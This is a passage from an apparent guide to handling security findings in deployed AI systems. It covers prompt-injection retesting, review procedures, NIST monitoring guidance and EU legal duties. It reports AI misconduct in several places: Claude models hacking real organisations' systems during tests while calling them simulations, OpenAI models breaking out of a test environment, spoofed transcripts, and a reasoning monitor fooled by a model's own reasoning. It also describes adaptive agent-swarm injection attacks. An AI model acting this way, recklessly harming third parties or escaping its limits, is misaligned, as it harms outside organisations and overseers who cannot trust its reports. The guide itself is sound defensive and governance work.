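In November, Google DeepMind researchers published a stronger test in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen AI agents worked together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tries. An attack succeeded if the target model took one specific action unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack failed.

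| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 7% | 5% | 1% |

A supplier that tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have reported a perfect score. The columns differ only in the attacker and the number of tries. A claim that a model "resists prompt injection" therefore needs to state which attacker was used and how many tries it had, and the claim goes out of date when a more capable attacking model appears.

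Attackers also improve with experience. When the strongest attacking agents could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 tries fell from 35% to 5%. An office where the same assistant handles many similar cases gives an attacker this kind of practice.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. The actions they asked for were also mostly harmless, which gave a model fewer signs of an attack than a request to steal a file would. In a smaller trial of an older Gemini model with its product defences on, their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone.

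For the housing office, a reasonable retest would go as follows:

1. Replay the original attack, then obvious variations of it.
2. Explain to testers who didn't write the fix how it works, and give them a fixed number of attempts to defeat it.
3. Keep some successful attacks hidden from the supplier, and use them only for the final check.
4. Run a few hundred ordinary requests to see what the fix has broken.
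5. Repeat the second step when the model changes or a much stronger attacking tool becomes available.

A small office can't do most of this itself, but it can ask the software company how many attacks were attempted, which model carried them out and what the results were. If the company answers "we could not reproduce the problem", the office can treat that as the result of the first step only.

### Side effects of a fix

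A fix can make the system worse at its job. The 14.8% loss of ability from CROW is an extreme case, but *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that removing a backdoor from inside a model is more likely to damage its usefulness than correcting its output is.

Filters cause wrongful refusals, and because attacks are rare, these can far outnumber the attacks they catch. Suppose the housing office receives 50,000 documents a year, ten of them hostile. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 509 documents, about 500 of them harmless. If the assistant ignores flagged documents, 500 tenants a year may wait for repairs because nobody has seen their requests. A caseworker should read the flagged documents instead. The office should also check whose documents are flagged, since a filter might wrongly flag translated letters, or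 letters from people who write in commands, more often than others.

Attackers can also exploit the filter. A landlord who wants the office to overlook a tenant's complaint could trigger the filter by slipping a suspicious sentence into a document on the same file. The filter is a new component with its own flaws, so it belongs in the component inventory and the risk assessment.

A repair can also weaken protection that used to work. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack its automatic checker, strengthened the checker using some of Apollo's successful attacks, and then had Apollo test it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, so the change was worth making. A supplier that retested only the earlier failures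 would have seen the improvement but not the new misses.

### Changing the mitigation plan

The mitigation plan is the list of safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. For each change, the office needs to record who is responsible, when it took effect, what evidence shows that it works and what would make the office look at it again. After the hidden-text finding, part of the plan might read:

| Change | Owner | Date | Evidence | Reopen if |
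|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case-management system lets the assistant open only the record on the screen | Case-management team leader | 27 September | Rule checked; 40 direct requests for other records, all refused | Anyone changes the assistant's account |
| Replies can't load pictures from other websites | Software company | 4 October | Browser logs from 200 test replies | The company changes how replies appear |
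| A filter flags hidden instructions for a caseworker | Software company | 11 October | 12 of 400 adaptive attacks got through; 4 of 500 ordinary letters wrongly flagged | The model changes, or more than 5% get through in a later test |
| Staff search all uploads since 1 June | Security officer | 18 October | List of files searched and suspicious ones found | Someone publishes a new way to hide text |

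An entry such as "Improve security of uploads" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether it had been done. The owner should be a person or a named role within the company, so the office knows whom to call. A substantial change may need new legal approval.

### When to close a finding

Suppliers often close a finding when they release the fix. For a deployer this is too early, because the fix may not be installed everywhere and nobody may have checked the exposure window. The office should close it only when:

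- people who didn't write the fix have tested it against the agreed number and kind of attacks;
- every affected copy has the fix or is out of use, including backups and any models trained on affected data;
- staff have replaced any credentials an attacker could have taken;
- the search of the exposure window is finished, or the record states which days nobody can check;
- the side effects are within limits that the office set before the test;
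- the named official has accepted the residual risk in writing;
- someone has lifted each interim control or made it permanent.

NIST adds that organisations should set criteria for putting an updated component back into service, and should retire but preserve components that can't meet them. It also asks organisations to tell others who rely on the system about the remaining risks. Here, that includes the neighbouring city that copied the housing office's assessment.

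Some weaknesses will never be fully fixed. The filter still lets through 12 of 400 attacks, so hidden text can still steer the housing assistant. The office can close the repair work but should keep the weakness on its list of accepted risks, with a date when the acceptance expires. If the entry says only "closed", a manager who next spring wants the assistant to search across tenants again may restore its old permissions without realising that they made the attack dangerous.

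## Running a post-deployment security review

An organisation needs to recheck the risks it has accepted from time to time, because the system, the attackers and the people affected all change. A post-deployment security review is an organised examination of a live system's security that ends in recorded decisions. Some reviews are scheduled and others follow a finding.

The housing office has reason to hold a security review in November. After the hidden-text attack, the office restricted the assistant to one tenant's record at a time in the case-management system, but nobody tested the search index, which holds separate copies of the letters tenants upload. A tester now logs in as a junior caseworker, asks about damp on a street that a colleague covers, and gets passages from nine tenants' medical letters. The assumption about the index's access rights has therefore been false since launch.

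### What starts a review and who attends

The office's triggers already cover a finding that breaks a written assumption. The office should add triggers for a similar flaw at another organisation and for a cause that turns up a second time. Anthropic's search of its own records in July 2026 is an example of the first. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic described three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other laboratories to look for incidents too.

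| Who attends | What the others need from them |
|---|---|
| A chair from outside the product team | Keeps to the order of questions and writes down disagreements |
| Security lead | Shows what an attacker could do and which days the logs cover |
| Engineers from the software company, and from the AI developer if the model is involved | Explain how the component works and what a fix would change |
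| System owner, here the head of housing | Describes what staff would lose if a function went off |
| Lawyer | Identifies deadlines and duties to tell people |
| Someone who speaks for tenants | Explains who could be hurt and how they would want to hear about it |

The last seat is the easiest to leave empty because security findings are confidential. But an adviser from a tenants' group, for example, can sign a confidentiality agreement and attend only the discussion of harm. In a small office, one person may have to fill two seats, but the system owner shouldn't chair the review because the owner has to answer for any interruption to the service.

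Before the meeting, everyone needs the current risk assessment with its list of assumptions, the tester's steps and results, the component inventory, the status of each interim control, and the decisions from the last two reviews. For this finding, they also need a list of who is allowed to open which folders. If a document is missing, the group can set a deadline for it and continue.

### The order of questions

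1. What has someone demonstrated, and what do people only suspect? The tester read nine tenants' letters from a caseworker's account. Nobody has shown that an outsider could do it.
2. Is anyone still exposed? The duty officer has taken tenants' letters out of the search, so the assistant can find only policy manuals.
3. Which assumption is false, and which claims relied on it?
4. Did anyone use the flaw? The assistant went live on 3 March, so the search of the logs starts there.
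5. Why did the flaw exist, why did the tests miss it, and which other systems share the cause?
6. How much of the assessment does the office need to redo, and which safeguards will change?
7. Who accepts or refuses the residual risk?

The order of the questions matters because a group that begins by asking whether the service can stay on will tend to favor evidence for the answer it wants. Some answers will be provisional at a first meeting, and the group should record them as provisional.

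For each decision, the chair writes down the evidence, the person responsible and the date. One entry might read, "Rebuild the index with access rights. Software company, 20 November. Evidence: 60 questions from six accounts, none returning a file that the account cannot open." As in the risk assessment, the chair should also record rejected proposals and why they were rejected. One reason might be that encrypting the index wouldn't have stopped a logged-in caseworker.

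### A model timetable

These times are illustrative. Legal deadlines may be shorter, and a flaw that attackers are already using calls for a faster pace.

| Serious finding | Work | Decisions by the end |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The tester repeats the finding from a second account. The duty officer limits the harm and saves the logs. The lawyer checks which deadlines have started. | What stays switched off, and who chairs |
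| First week | The group meets by the third day. Staff trace the affected claims, search the logs and warn any tenant who may be in danger. | How much to reassess, and whom to tell |
| First month | The software company rebuilds the index, and people who didn't write the fix test it. The group finds the root cause, checks other systems and meets again. | Whether to accept the residual risk, and whether the finding meets the criteria for closing |

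If the fix isn't ready after a month, the group should meet anyway. Otherwise a temporary restriction can become permanent without anyone approving it, or a manager can lift it because it has been in place so long.

A routine quarterly review can fit into two hours if people do the testing beforehand.

| Minutes | Subject |
|---|---|
| 20 | Unfinished actions from earlier reviews, and accepted risks that are about to expire |
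| 25 | Findings since the last review, including a few that staff patched and logged |
| 30 | Results of fresh tests on two written assumptions |
| 20 | Changes to components, permissions and suppliers |
| 15 | Complaints, and harm to tenants |
| 10 | Decisions, owners and dates |

The half-hour on assumptions is most likely to reveal something like the index flaw. If the office reviews two assumptions a quarter, it will need three years to get through an assessment with 24, so it should begin with those whose failure would do permanent harm.

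### Finding the root cause

An organisation uses root-cause analysis to find out what allowed a flaw to occur, so that it can prevent similar ones. Suppose the office and the software company trace the index flaw together.

The immediate cause is that the indexing program reads files through an administrator's account, which can open everything, and stores their text without a list of who may read each one. The company wrote the program for a customer whose documents were all public. When it adapted the product for the housing office, the contract listed the folders to copy but did not mention access rights. The company and the office each assumed the other was responsible for permissions, so nobody took responsibility for access once a file had left its original folder.

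Stopping the analysis at "the programmer forgot the permissions" would lead to one corrected program and perhaps a training course. For each cause, reviewers can ask whether the flaw would still have occurred without it. A more careful programmer might have prevented this flaw. A named person responsible for access to copied files would also have prevented it, and could prevent the next one.

The launch tests missed the vulnerability because the office ran all 300 from the project manager's account, which could open every file. The tests could check whether answers were correct, but not whether they revealed information the user had no right to see. In September the testers tried to open other tenants' records in the case-management system, where they expected trouble, but did not test the index. The remedy is to test an account for each type of user with questions whose answers are in files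 that user may not open.

To find other systems with the same problem, the office has to look for any that copy files without preserving their access permissions. Searching the component inventory for the indexing program finds the planning department's assistant, which comes from the same company, but misses a reporting tool that copies case notes into a spreadsheet every night. The tool shares no software with the assistant, but anyone in the finance team can open the spreadsheet.

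Here the code, the contract and the tests all failed, and correcting any of the three would have prevented the flaw or caught it before launch. The record should list all three with a separate action for each, because a chain of "why" questions can give the impression that there is one root cause.

### What NIST asks for after deployment

The part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework called MANAGE 4 covers how organisations respond to risks, recover from failures and communicate about them once a system is in use. It asks them to:

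- carry out a monitoring plan that lets users comment, appeal against results and override them, and that covers incident response, recovery, changes and retirement;
- build measurable improvements into updates, and regularly consult the people with an interest in the system;
- tell those concerned, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and document how they tracked and dealt with them.

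MANAGE 4 sets no deadlines and doesn't list who should attend, so two organisations could both follow it and hold very different reviews. It also leaves room for argument about whether a late finding counts as an incident or an error. The index flaw looks like an error that tenants should hear about, but a reluctant organisation could maintain that a weakness nobody has exploited is neither. The office should settle this in its own policy.

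NIST has since collected evidence on why monitoring is difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team sorted passages from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring.

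| Category | NIST's question | Example from the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does it find the right repairs policy? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Does the overnight server finish on time? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Do caseworkers notice a wrong summary? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a caseworker read a colleague's files? |
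| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Does the index drop letters that the office had to delete? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of tenants wait longer for repairs? |

The study's security category has only one barrier of its own, detecting deceptive behaviour by a system that acts differently when monitored. Most problems that affect security are in the study's general findings. Participants were unsure where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary vulnerability, and what to do after detecting an anomaly. They described logs scattered across separate systems, outside applications whose use of their data they couldn't see, and colleagues who used AI tools through personal accounts. They also cited a lack of incentives to report incidents.

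Monitoring can also create a security problem. The housing office needs to log every prompt and reply so that it can search an exposure window, but those logs will contain tenants' diagnoses. The review should therefore treat the log store as a component with its own access rights and deletion date.

Rao and colleagues recorded what people find difficult but did not measure how often each problem leads to harm. Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop comments, for instance, which might reflect who came to the workshops. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, but the study does not provide any. An organisation can use the six categories as a checklist for the quarterly agenda, but will have to choose its own tests and thresholds.

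### Anthropic's review of four incidents

Few organisations publish their reviews. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), one of the most detailed, examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access and set no limit on where the models could look, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until additional monitoring revealed it.

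PBS reported that two of the three organisations in the first announcement told Anthropic they hadn't detected the activity. Christopher Whyte, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in VCU News' *Here’s how a second major hacking incident is exposing the fragility*, found it most striking that "nobody noticed".

Anthropic had to widen its search twice. The records it searched are transcripts, which contain what a model wrote and did during a test.

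| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, reported in July | About 141,000 | Three incidents, the earliest from April |
| Second, in August | A set that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Third, reported in September | About 481 million | The same four, and nothing of similar or worse severity |

The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff discovered this while gathering material for METR, a research organisation that was to investigate the incidents independently. As a result, the date of the earliest known incident moved back by about three months.

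The third search had two stages. The first selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them in the second. The search found all four known incidents again. This is a sensible check because missing any of them would have revealed a fault in the search, but four incidents make a small test. A method that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4), and these four may have been easier to find because the company already knew what they looked like.

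### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had kept calling the real internet a simulation, so they appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

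Several experiments led to the change. In one, the researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence the model had seen during its incident, piece by piece. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this for about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, the researchers edited the evidence at a chosen moment and reran the model from there. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route.

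Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and had been recklessly willing to cause harm in pursuit of a task. It had seen milder forms of both faults before. It reviewed training data and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning had declined in newer models, and the company suspects changes in training were responsible.

Anthropic was more definite about why its pre-release tests had missed the problem. None had combined mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real with an exercise that had no intended solution within the permitted systems. The company has added tests of this kind, strengthened its monitoring and test environments, and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes these changes.

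Anthropic then checked whether its safeguards would have caught the original incidents. Any review should do this before counting a new safeguard as a repair. Its live blocking monitors would have caught them reliably. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This failure is close to the barrier in NIST's security category, although Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The replica really was a simulation, so those rates may not apply to live systems.

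Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of trials when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This result is relevant to any office that plans to fix a flaw by adding a sentence to the prompt.

### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic published the transcript of the most serious incident, so other researchers can test its interpretation of that incident. They can't repeat the search of 481 million transcripts or examine the training data. One of the four models was an internal research model that outsiders can't run. AI graders classified many of the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that people could not check them all. Anthropic had also studied the fourth incident only briefly.

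METR's investigation was meant to fill some of these gaps. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

An earlier METR investigation shows why a reviewer needs more than transcripts. METR spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A reviewer should compare a system's account of its actions with logs that the system can't write to, such as network logs.

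### When the finder and the company disagree

In October 2026, the security company Cathedral reported that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Anthropic confirmed the access but disputed much of the rest of Cathedral's account.

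| Subject | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Under 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| What the agents reached | Pay, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages about advanced models | A limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, with no source code, model weights or customer conversations |
| Conduct | Kept access to data to the minimum | Cathedral broke some programme rules and didn't disclose all its activity |
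| Importance | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |

Much of what the two companies say can be true at once. The 12 hours may cover only the route that worked, and a system can hold messages about advanced models without holding any model weights. In judging severity, Cathedral emphasises how far a determined attacker might have gone, while Anthropic points to what the agents actually touched. Anthropic adds that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

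Cathedral and Anthropic both have something to gain from how serious the breach appears. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it, so a dramatic finding is good advertising. Anthropic would like its customers to hear that little happened. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to read Cathedral's draft report. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Post's story, Stamos thought the problem was significant and said Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Other outsiders have less information to judge by, since neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws.

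A review can make progress without settling who is right about national security. If a company's risk assessment assumed that its sales and HR software could not expose confidential discussions of its models, that assumption is false under both accounts, and the reassessment can start there.

When a company searches its logs after a vulnerability is reported, it has to separate the finder's traces from those of a possible attacker, and it can't do so without a full list of what the finder did and when. The company should use its disclosure policy to ask for that list at the start, and to name someone outside both the company and the finder's organisation who will rate the severity if the two disagree.

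Anthropic switched off the affected software, which was a sound interim control, and switched it back on once the suppliers confirmed a fix. However, a supplier's confirmation is weaker evidence than a test by the customer, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether Anthropic ran its own test.

### Who reviews, and who can overrule the product team

Internal reviewers know the system and can start the same day. But they also work alongside the people whose decisions they judge, and may depend on the same manager for promotion. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Anthropic worked with Irregular on its first review, although Irregular ran the test environment that was wrongly connected. Anthropic probably needed Irregular's help to find out how the machines were set up, but a third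 party should judge whether either company was careless.

External reviewers are more willing to reach an unwelcome conclusion, at least when they can publish it. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR, which also had unpublished material from Anthropic, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A review is not independent if the company can choose the reviewer, limit what the reviewer sees and veto publication. A European code includes provisions on access for external evaluators of the most capable models.

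A small office can't hire METR, but it could exchange reviewers with the neighbouring city that uses the same assistant. The reviewers would know the product and wouldn't depend on the managers of the office they were reviewing. They might share blind spots, so an occasional test by a security firm would still be worthwhile.

An independent reviewer is of little use if they can only advise. At the housing office, the security officer should be able to keep a function switched off even if the head of housing objects. The head of housing can appeal to the official who accepts residual risk, and the function stays off until that official decides. If the official promised the city council that the assistant would save money this year, someone else should hear the appeal. If suspending a system could injure people, as with the hospital's scan list, the appeal needs to be decided within hours.

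Outside researchers need a different kind of protection, because some of what they do could look like a crime. Many organisations include a safe harbour in their disclosure policies, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. The promise binds only the organisation that makes it. The housing office can't give permission to attack the AI developer's servers, and it can't promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges. Its policy should therefore list which systems researchers may test, including any third-party software whose owner has agreed, and require them to stop as soon as they see a tenant's personal data. Such details can matter a great deal when the way in is through someone else's product, as Cathedral's dispute shows.

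### Signs that a review exists only on paper

If an organisation's quarterly reviews have never changed an assumption, it may be learning nothing from them. If an honest review had a one-in-five chance of finding a false assumption, 12 in a row would find none only about 7% of the time (0.8^12). A clean record over three years is possible, but it is a good reason to ask how the reviewers tested the assumptions and whose account they relied on.

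Another warning sign is that the official has accepted every risk. This can be innocent, since a good team may fix the worst problems before the meeting. In that case, the records should show functions the team withdrew or conditions the official attached. If 30 acceptances contain no conditions or expiry dates, the official is probably approving risks without scrutinizing them.

The same root cause may also recur under different names. For example, an office might fix one prompt injection after another without ever changing its assumption about uploaded files. Grouping the past two years' findings by root cause instead of by component makes the repetition easy to see.

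Smaller signs include minutes drafted before the test results arrived, actions whose deadlines change at every meeting, and a tenants' representative who has been listed as "to be confirmed" since launch. Someone outside the review can check it by picking one action marked complete, asking its owner for the evidence, and repeating the test.

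## Legal duties for AI systems and software products

The housing and benefits offices have so far set their own deadlines for dealing with a vulnerability. The law adds further deadlines, which depend on the kind of system, whether an organisation makes or only uses it, and often whether anyone has exploited the flaw. The two main laws in the European Union are the AI Act, most of whose duties for "high-risk" systems have not started yet, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which has required manufacturers to report some vulnerabilities since September 2026.

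Suppose the benefits office is in an EU city. Hidden text in a payslip can make its assistant copy details from another applicant's file into a letter, and nobody knows whether an attacker has tried it.

### Which systems are high-risk

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its provider intends it for certain sensitive uses. These uses fall in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Access to essential services includes judging who qualifies for welfare benefits.

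The benefits assistant only summarises documents for the caseworkers who make that judgement. A provider may classify a system as not high-risk if it does preparatory work of this kind and poses no significant risk of harm. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, that the authorities can disagree with the classification, so the provider's written justification is very important. A vulnerability can make that justification false. If the software company wrote that the assistant posed no significant risk, the payslip attack contradicts that claim, and the company should review the classification first.

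Assume from here on that the assistant is high-risk.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 9, 15, 20, 26 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

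If a system is already on the market by then, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. In the adopted regulation, the 2030 deadline covers only these older systems, although the law firm Cooley gives it for public-authority systems in general. A benefits assistant that first went on sale in January 2028 would have to comply from its first day, while the one the office uses now might not have to until 2030.

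It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and serious incidents, take effect. The regulation did not postpone them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A provider could argue, probably correctly, that it has nothing to report before then, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument if it learns that its system has contributed to a death.

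### What the provider must do

Once the rules apply, a researcher's email about the payslip sets off several duties for the software company, which is the assistant's provider.

Under the European Commission's published text of *Article 72*, the company must collect and analyse data on the assistant's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources, which would include the researcher. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

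*Article 9* makes risk management a continuous process. The company must evaluate risks that its monitoring reveals and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article sets no deadline for doing this when a risk is found late. It requires measures against "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks but doesn't mention measures against risks that emerge from monitoring. A company can't rely on this omission for long, because a flaw that somebody has reported is a known risk.

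Article 15 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit vulnerabilities and alter their use, output or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make a model err. The payslip fits the last description fairly well. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of security, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. An assistant doesn't automatically break the law because hidden text can steer it. If it did, hardly any product built on a language model could comply. The company might be able to defend an assistant that can open only the case on the caseworker's screen, but it would have much more trouble defending one that can open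 40,000 files when 30% of test attacks succeed.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. Having reason to think so is enough, so the provider can't avoid this duty by declining to reach a conclusion.

Article 20 also requires a provider that becomes aware that its system "presents a risk" to immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. The Act takes the meaning of this phrase from EU product-safety law. Roughly, a system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose, even if no one has been harmed yet.

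### What the deployer must do

Under *Article 26*, if the benefits office has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may present a risk in this sense, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

That last duty could be a problem for the hospital whose AI moves urgent brain scans up the list, because Article 26 makes no exception for cases where suspending the system does more harm than the flaw. The hospital's best argument would be that its interim controls had already reduced the risk to an acceptable level, so the system no longer presented a risk in the legal sense. It should put that argument in writing the same day and send it to the authority, because a regulator might disagree. The duty will apply to systems in medical devices from August 2028.

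Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the benefits office kept its logs for only six months, it would have none from the first two of the eight months it was exposed, so it makes sense to keep them longer where data-protection law allows.

Under *Article 27*, public bodies and some private organisations must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers:

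- how and how often they will use the system;
- who is likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if a risk materialises.

The deployer must update this information if it considers that any part "has changed or is no longer up to date". This is broader than the triggers in the ISO standards, most of which concern changes. The payslip flaw changed nothing in the system, but the office's description of the risks is out of date once the office knows about the 200 people in hiding. It would be strange if the duty covered only assessments that became wrong later, although a lawyer could argue that a description that was wrong from the start was never up to date.

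The duty to update the assessment depends on what the deployer "considers", and Article 27 sets no deadline. It is also unclear whether the deployer has to send the updated version to the authority, as it must with the original. A deployer may rely on an existing assessment in similar cases, but Article 27 doesn't require anyone to send that deployer later corrections.

### Serious incidents

If someone has used the flaw, the provider may have to report a serious incident. The categories are:

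- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first.

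The time can start running when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the benefits office spends a week discussing a leak before calling the software company, the company may have only eight of its 15 days left. Article 26 therefore requires the office to tell the provider immediately, and the contract should name the person to call.

After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before doing any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the causes. This gives the provider another reason to save the model, prompts and settings before it repairs anything.

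A letter that reveals another applicant's diagnosis would probably count as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A flaw that nobody has exploited usually won't count as an incident, though some lawyers might argue that exposing 40,000 files already breaches the duty to keep personal data secure, even if nobody reads them. The Commission was due to issue guidance on serious incidents in August 2025 and published a draft for consultation that September.

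The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It requires the office to report a personal data breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It also requires organisations, where necessary, to review a data-protection impact assessment when the risk changes. This requirement is the closest thing to a legal duty to reassess the present benefits assistant.

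### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which means connected hardware and software on the EU market. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues write in *Get Ready*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, that the reporting duties apply to products of any age.

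Whether the Act covers an AI product depends largely on where the software runs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, software that runs on the user's side is a product, while software that people only access remotely is not. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that the guidance isn't binding, although regulators are likely to follow it.

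| AI product | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| An assistant that people install on their phones | Yes |
| A robot or security camera with built-in AI | Yes |
| The benefits assistant, installed on the office's own servers | Probably |
| The same assistant on the software company's servers, opened in a browser | Probably not |
| A cloud service that an installed app needs in order to work | Yes, if the app's maker is responsible for the service; a model rented from another company may fall outside |
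| An AI medical device | No, because medical device law applies instead |

The same flaw in the same assistant can therefore require a report to the authorities for one city's deployment but not for another's, just because the second city chose the hosted version.

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. For an exploited vulnerability, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out three steps:

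1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it;
2. a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of it;
3. a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available.

If the software company finds proof of an attack at 5 p.m. on a Friday, it must send the warning by 5 p.m. on Saturday and the notification by 5 p.m. on Monday. The warning has to include little more than the company, the product and where it is on sale, so the company can send the warning before it understands the attack.

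The due date for the final report is harder to determine for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix. The reporting form records when a "corrective or mitigating measure" became available, so a filter that stops most attacks presumably starts the 14-day period for submitting the report.

Manufacturers file each report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to a national response team, which shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The public usually doesn't see it. The manufacturer must separately tell affected users how to protect themselves, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for this. If the manufacturer takes too long, the national team can tell users instead. These notices are the most useful part of the Act for a deployer, which might otherwise hear nothing until the supplier publishes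 an advisory.

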